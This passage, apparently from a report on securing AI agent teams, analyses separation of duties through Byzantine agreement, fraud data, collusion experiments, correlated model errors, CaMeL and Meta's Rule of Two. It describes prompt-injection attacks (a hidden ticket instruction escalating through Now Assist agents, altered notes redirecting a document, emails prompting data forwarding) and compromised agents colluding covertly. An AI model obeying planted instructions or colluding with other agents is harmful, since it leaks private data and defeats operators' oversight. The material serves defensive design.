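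If either reviewer can block a request, two independent reviewers will block more honest requests than two correlated ones, because correlated reviewers more often reject the same requests. For example, if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of honest requests, two independent reviewers would block 9.75% of them, compared with 7.4% at a correlation of 0.5.

Using different models is not enough to make reviewers independent. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, because these could carry information between users. A team's shared memory is one such mechanism, and a false note in it can mislead reviewers even if they are built on different models.

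### Agreement among possible traitors

If every payment needs the approver's consent, a malicious approver can stop all payments. A team can avoid this by voting, but a traitor may then tell different members different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

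1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Three generals cannot guarantee that loyal lieutenants will obey a loyal commander and act alike if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave contradictory orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 is loyal and was told to retreat, he has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things.

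A commander and three lieutenants can still coordinate if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received, and each follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each of the other two has two true reports and one false one, so both follow the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

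In general, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 members. Lamport and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If 3f generals could withstand f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and so withstand one traitor, which is impossible. A team of seven can therefore tolerate two traitors but not three, which would take a team of ten. Yang and colleagues give the same example for AI agents. A team of seven with three traitors may still agree, but agreement is no longer guaranteed.

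Tolerating more traitors also takes many more messages. With Lamport and colleagues' basic method, passing on a single order takes 9 messages among four members, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten, when each team must withstand as many traitors as its size allows.

### What the proof assumes

The method works only if every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and members can tell when a message is missing. A shared memory that doesn't record who wrote each note doesn't meet the second condition.

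The proof also assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly, and language models may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of their starting numbers. Although every agent was honest and had no reason to prefer any number, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid agreement. Many of the other runs ran out of time. Merely mentioning in the instructions that traitors might be present lowered the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

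Berdoz and colleagues used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and stronger models might do better. The agents negotiated in their own words instead of running Lamport and colleagues' procedure. An operator can have ordinary software run that procedure, exchanging and counting the votes, so that each language model only has to supply its own vote.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to language-model agents because their output varies at random and the number of compromised agents can change during a run. Having agents cast votes that ordinary software can count, such as yes or no, largely answers the first objection. The second is more serious because, in a team of seven that already has two compromised agents, the guarantee no longer holds if teammates mislead one more agent.

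Signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 members. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. A group of three generals can then tolerate one traitor among them, because the lieutenants can show each other their signed orders. If a treacherous commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", both lieutenants see the contradiction and follow the same fallback rule, such as retreating.

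An operator can sign agents' messages with standard cryptography, but a signature proves only who sent a message. In the software team, the hijacked researcher's note would have carried a valid signature, because the researcher did write it.

Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system whose computers all depend on one radar. If the radar is faulty, their method ensures only that every computer uses the same wrong reading. They therefore recommend several radars as well as several computers. The analysts' unanimous vote for a harmful package, described earlier, had the same weakness.

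The bound takes the number of traitors as given, but that number depends on how similar the agents are. Suppose a hidden instruction reaches all seven agents and has a 10% chance of hijacking each one. If the agents react independently, it hijacks three or more of them in 2.6% of attacks. If all seven run the same model and always react alike, it hijacks the whole team in 10% of attacks, leaving no honest agents for a vote.

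## Separation of duties in audits and experiments

Proofs about separation of duties assume that everyone follows the rules and that too few members conspire to defeat them. Records of real frauds show how these assumptions fail. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) draws on a worldwide survey of the association's members, which collected 2,402 cases of people who defrauded their own employers. The median loss was $104,000.

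### What fraud examiners found

The examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases and a lack of management review in another 18%. In 19%, somebody overrode an existing control. For example, a manager might tell a clerk to release a payment without the second signature. A two-person rule offers little protection if one person can waive it, and an agent team has the same weakness if its orchestrator can skip the reviewer.

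Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and automated transaction monitoring 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed about a quarter of the frauds. Dividing a task might therefore help even when it doesn't prevent a theft, because more colleagues see each transaction and can report it, though the survey did not test this.

Nearly half of the frauds involved more than one culprit, and these cost far more.

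| Number of culprits | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that culprits who work together get around controls more easily. But seniority could explain part of the difference in losses, since owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000 and ordinary employees $50,000. Some large frauds may also need several people for practical reasons. Many accomplices were outsiders, with vendors making up 29% and customers 11%. Rules that divide work among employees don't bind a supplier who inflates an invoice and shares the proceeds with the buyer.

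When separation of duties stops more of the frauds attempted by lone employees, group frauds make up a larger share of those that remain, so that share does not show that the control fails half the time. Suppose that lone employees at a set of companies attempt 100 frauds a year and groups attempt 20. A two-person rule that stops 90 of the lone frauds and none of the group frauds cuts the total from 120 to 30 but raises the share that involve collusion from 17% to 67%.

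The survey also can't measure the effect of separation directly. It compared employers with and without each of 18 controls, but separation of duties appears only in a checklist at the end. The closest of the 18 is a policy of rotating jobs or requiring holidays, which puts a second person in charge of the work for a while. Employers with such a policy had a median loss of $65,000 and took eight months to detect the fraud, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for those without one. The policy might explain the difference, but it was also four times as common in organisations with at least 100 employees as in smaller ones, which differ in many other ways. Examiners reported that 12% of the culprits had been unwilling to share duties or had other "control issues", but as with the saboteurs' warning signs, nobody knows how many honest colleagues were the same.

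Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and only if they had finished it and were reasonably sure who was responsible. Since 29% of them had investigated more than 20 frauds in two years, the survey leaves out many small thefts, which probably makes collusion look more common than it is. The survey also misses conspiracies that nobody discovered, which makes collusion look less common.

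### Whether two people are more honest than one

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the researcher sees every decision and chooses who works alone. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the rule that two people must approve an official decision. In the game, a briber offers an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter triples. The official can refuse the money, or accept it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour costs the official 4 units, earns the briber 16, and takes 24 from other participants or a charity.

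In some sessions two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could chat for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest option took effect. Either official could therefore stop the deal. Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals, while pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If the two officials in a pair had decided independently at the lone officials' rate, both would have agreed to about 6% of the deals.

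The game's incentives probably explain this. An official earns the most in a single round by keeping the bribe and doing nothing in return. But the same players met for ten rounds, and a briber who gets nothing soon stops paying. Schikora argues that pairs were better at seeing this, so they returned favours more reliably, particularly for large bribes.

The experiment had 192 participants, only 28 pairs of officials, and no risk of punishment. The instructions did not mention bribery. Most importantly, both officials profited from the deal they were supposed to prevent. The two-person rule seems to do less harm, and perhaps some good, when it applies to the people offering the bribe instead. In that version of the game, it had no effect in a single round and reduced bribes over repeated rounds.

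*Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, combined 34 papers on experiments in which people lied together, covering 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. In the most common task, one player privately rolls a die and reports the number to a partner, who then rolls another die and reports that number. If the reports match, each player earns the number reported. Otherwise, neither earns anything. This resembles a company in which one employee writes a report and another has to approve it.

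To compare different tasks, Leib and colleagues measured how far each group's earnings lay between what honesty would bring and the maximum:

dishonesty = (group's report − expected honest report) / (maximum report − expected honest report)

Honest pairs in the dice task would earn 3.5 × 1/6, or about 0.58, per round on average. A pair that reports two fours scores (4 − 0.58) / (6 − 0.58), or 63%. Luck could explain one such report but not an average that high over many rounds. Across all the experiments the average was 36%, so groups lied a good deal but passed up most of the possible gains. They lied more when the stakes were high and less when the lie hurt a third party. In repeated dice games, players lied more if their partners did, and lying increased over time.

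In these experiments, nobody detected or punished lies, and in most of them everyone in the group gained from lying. A company's approver is supposed to be in a different position. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, studied 2,506 people in nine countries and gave a separate monitor the job of detecting, reporting and penalising bribery. Bribery fell substantially because people expected the monitor to expose them. A second person may therefore be a good check if they have no share in the deal, which experiments on people who share the proceeds model poorly.

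Conspirators also have to trust each other. In *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025) changed the dice game so that the second player could earn more at the first player's expense by reporting one less than the first player. The 378 students played 30 rounds in groups of six. Some saw everyone's past reports, while others saw only their current partner's previous report.

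When players could see everyone's record, both members of a pair reported a six in 39% of their games. Pairs with limited information did so in only 9 to 12% of games, while honest reporting would produce two sixes in about 3%. Second players with limited information reported sixes less often than they had when rolling alone, so the fear or temptation of betrayal reduced cheating. By chance, the group with public records had more experienced players, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

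An employer could make collusion harder by changing who approves whose work, so that would-be conspirators do not learn whom they can rely on. This may be one reason job rotation is associated with smaller losses in the fraud survey. In an agent team, a shared memory that records how strictly each reviewer has judged past requests would show a malicious agent which reviewers are lenient. The operator needs that record to audit the reviewers, but the agents under review do not need access to it.

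### When extra guards reduce security

Even honest checkers may do their job less well when there are more of them. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, because any guard could be an insider threat. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a force of five has a 0.5% chance of including one who would, and a force of 50 has a 4.9% chance. Whether that matters depends on what one guard can do alone. Adding a guard who holds a key to the vault adds a danger, but a guard who can only refuse to open it can at worst cause a delay.

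Guards may also relax because they expect colleagues to catch whatever they miss, which Sagan calls social shirking. Suppose a lone reviewer catches 90% of attacks. Two such reviewers, if their errors are independent, together miss only 1%. If each becomes less careful and catches only 70%, together they miss 9%, which is barely better than the 10% the lone reviewer misses. If each catches less than about 68%, the pair misses more than the lone reviewer.

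Managers can also lose the benefit of redundancy by taking greater risks because they feel protected. For example, an operator might let a coding agent change the live system because a reviewer reads every change. Sagan argues mainly from theory and past cases, which show how redundancy can backfire but not how often it does.

A reviewer agent may accept weak work if it sees that two colleagues have already approved it. An operator can have each reviewer give its verdict before seeing anyone else's. Planting known faults in the work and recording how many each reviewer catches would show whether any of them has become too lenient. Measuring only the team's combined result could hide a reviewer that approves everything.

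### Models that make the same mistakes

Separate verdicts help less if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

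This figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the correlation used earlier helps calculate how often two reviewers both miss an attack. If two models both fail on 10% of questions and agree on 60% of those failures, a team that trusts agreement will accept a wrong answer on 6% of questions. On the other 4%, the models disagree, which at least shows the team that something is wrong. Two reviewers that can only approve or reject give no such warning when both miss an attack, because both have approved it.

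Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes, which supports using a different company's model as the reviewer. However, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed, so an operator who chooses the two best models on the market may get less independence than they expect.

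All of these tests used ordinary questions, so they do not show how often one hidden instruction would fool two different models. An operator would have to run the same attacks against both models and count the attacks that fool both to find out. It may be easier to give the reviewer different evidence or a different method. For example, in the software team described at the start, a program that checks the package's name against an approved list has none of the weaknesses that the coder has when reading text.

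Compromised agents can deliberately cooperate even when they use different models, because they can coordinate through messages that look ordinary. If they do, their agreement is worthless as evidence.

### Dividing roles among agents

A common design assigns planning, acting and checking to different agents. The planner decides what to do but has no tools, the executor can use tools but cannot change the plan, and the checker can stop an action but cannot start one. The permissions matter more than the roles, because if all three agents can write to the live system, a hijacked checker can do as much damage as a hijacked executor.

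Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured a strict version of this separation in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, splits one assistant into two models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of steps.
2. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the facts the plan needs. It has no tools.
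3. The ordinary program carries out the steps, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each action.

An instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads the email, but it can still corrupt the data the plan uses. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. An attacker who altered the meeting notes could replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant would follow the plan but send the document to the attacker. The third part therefore has to track where data came from. It can refuse to send a private document to an address taken from an untrusted note, or ask the user first.

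On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a provable guarantee against the attacks its policies cover, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The design suits tasks that an agent can plan in advance but works poorly when the next step depends on what a document says. It protects a single assistant from outsiders, and the tests did not include a malicious planner.

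The safety of a full agent team depends a lot on how the operator divides duties among the agents. The browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that separating planning from execution can be safer than splitting execution into pieces too small to judge.

### How authority leaks through delegation

Permissions may also fail to separate agents that can ask one another for help. Norm Hardy described an early case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to update a file of billing records. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to write its output to that file. The compiler used its own permission to carry out the user's request, and this destroyed the records.

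Agents are easier to confuse in this way because their requests are ordinary text. Suppose a support agent can read customers' emails but cannot pay anyone, and a finance agent can pay refunds that a manager has approved. A customer writes that the manager has approved a $900 refund. The support agent summarises this as "approved refund, $900", and the finance agent pays. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the summary leaves out that the approval was only the customer's claim.

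Yang and colleagues point out that a request can lose its origin, purpose or authority whenever an agent translates it, summarises it, stores it or passes it on. A weak agent that talks to a powerful one therefore needs as much protection as the powerful one.

*When AI Turns on Its Team* (2025) describes how AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated such a leak in a commercial product. In ServiceNow's Now Assist, agents on the same team could by default find one another and ask for help. A user with few permissions hid an instruction in a ticket. When an agent with a harmless job read the ticket for a more senior user, it had a more powerful agent read and change other records. The agents acted with the permissions of the senior user who had started the task, not those of the person who wrote the instruction.

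An obvious remedy is to let an agent act on a request only if the original requester could have done the same thing:

allowed actions = what the requester may do ∩ what the executor may do

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. This rule would have stopped Hardy's compiler from changing the billing file, because the user had no right to change it. But the rule would also block every refund, because the support agent cannot pay refunds itself and has to ask the finance agent. The team therefore needs a way to grant a narrow exception, such as a manager's approval for one customer, one amount and one day.

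The approval must also reach the finance agent in a form that no agent in between can rewrite. Software could attach a signed record of who made the request, who approved it and what it was for, and the payment tool could check the record before moving any money.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Separation can also apply to the abilities of a single agent. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta advised developers to let an agent have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

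- A: it processes untrustworthy input, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant with all three is vulnerable because a stranger can send it an instruction (A) to search the inbox for private messages (B) and forward them (C). Removing any one of the three stops that attack. If an agent needs all three, Meta advises supervising it, either by having a person approve its actions or through another reliable check. The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on detecting hidden instructions, since attackers familiar with a detector can usually find a way past it.

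Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties as safe. He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it should be able to change only things that do not matter, such as those inside a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

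The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because the developer has to decide in advance which systems are sensitive. Mythos 5 caused damage by publishing a package to a public library, which a developer might have classified as outside communication rather than access to a sensitive system.

A team can also break the rule as a whole even when each agent follows it. In the software team example, the researcher reads the web but has no access to the live system, so it lacks B. The coder has that access and can make changes. It never visits the web, but it reads the researcher's notes, which contain text from the web, so an operator should treat it as processing untrustworthy input (A). The operator should apply the rule to each path through the team. Starting a new session doesn't help if the new session reads the old notes.

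The rule also covers only attacks that arrive through input. An agent that is malicious because of its training could misuse private data and outside communication without reading anything untrustworthy. Limiting it to two properties would reduce what it could do, but with B and C it could still leak a company's secrets.

### What separation costs

Every division of work creates handoffs, and each handoff takes time, can lose information and gives an attacker another message to tamper with. If each handoff preserves an important detail 95% of the time, the detail survives four handoffs only 81% of the time. Three agents that all talk to one another need three channels, while six need 15. Passing on the full record instead of a summary would preserve more details, but it would also pass on any hidden instructions and let every agent see all the private data.

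Structured handoffs avoid some of this trade-off. The support agent could send the finance agent an order number and an amount, with no free text, and the finance agent could look up the rest. This works for refunds but not for a research summary, whose value lies in the text. Requiring a person's approval instead leads to the approval fatigue described earlier.

Operators can keep these costs down by requiring a second agent only for actions that could do serious harm. Suppose the second agent's check costs $0.50 and stops 90% of attacks, and one action in 10,000 is an attack. Each check prevents an average loss of 0.9 × 0.0001 × M, where M is the damage from one successful attack, so it is worth paying for when M exceeds about $5,600. That would justify checking a $20,000 payment but not a calendar entry. If the second agent tends to make the same mistakes as the first and stops only 45%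 of attacks, the threshold doubles to about $11,100.
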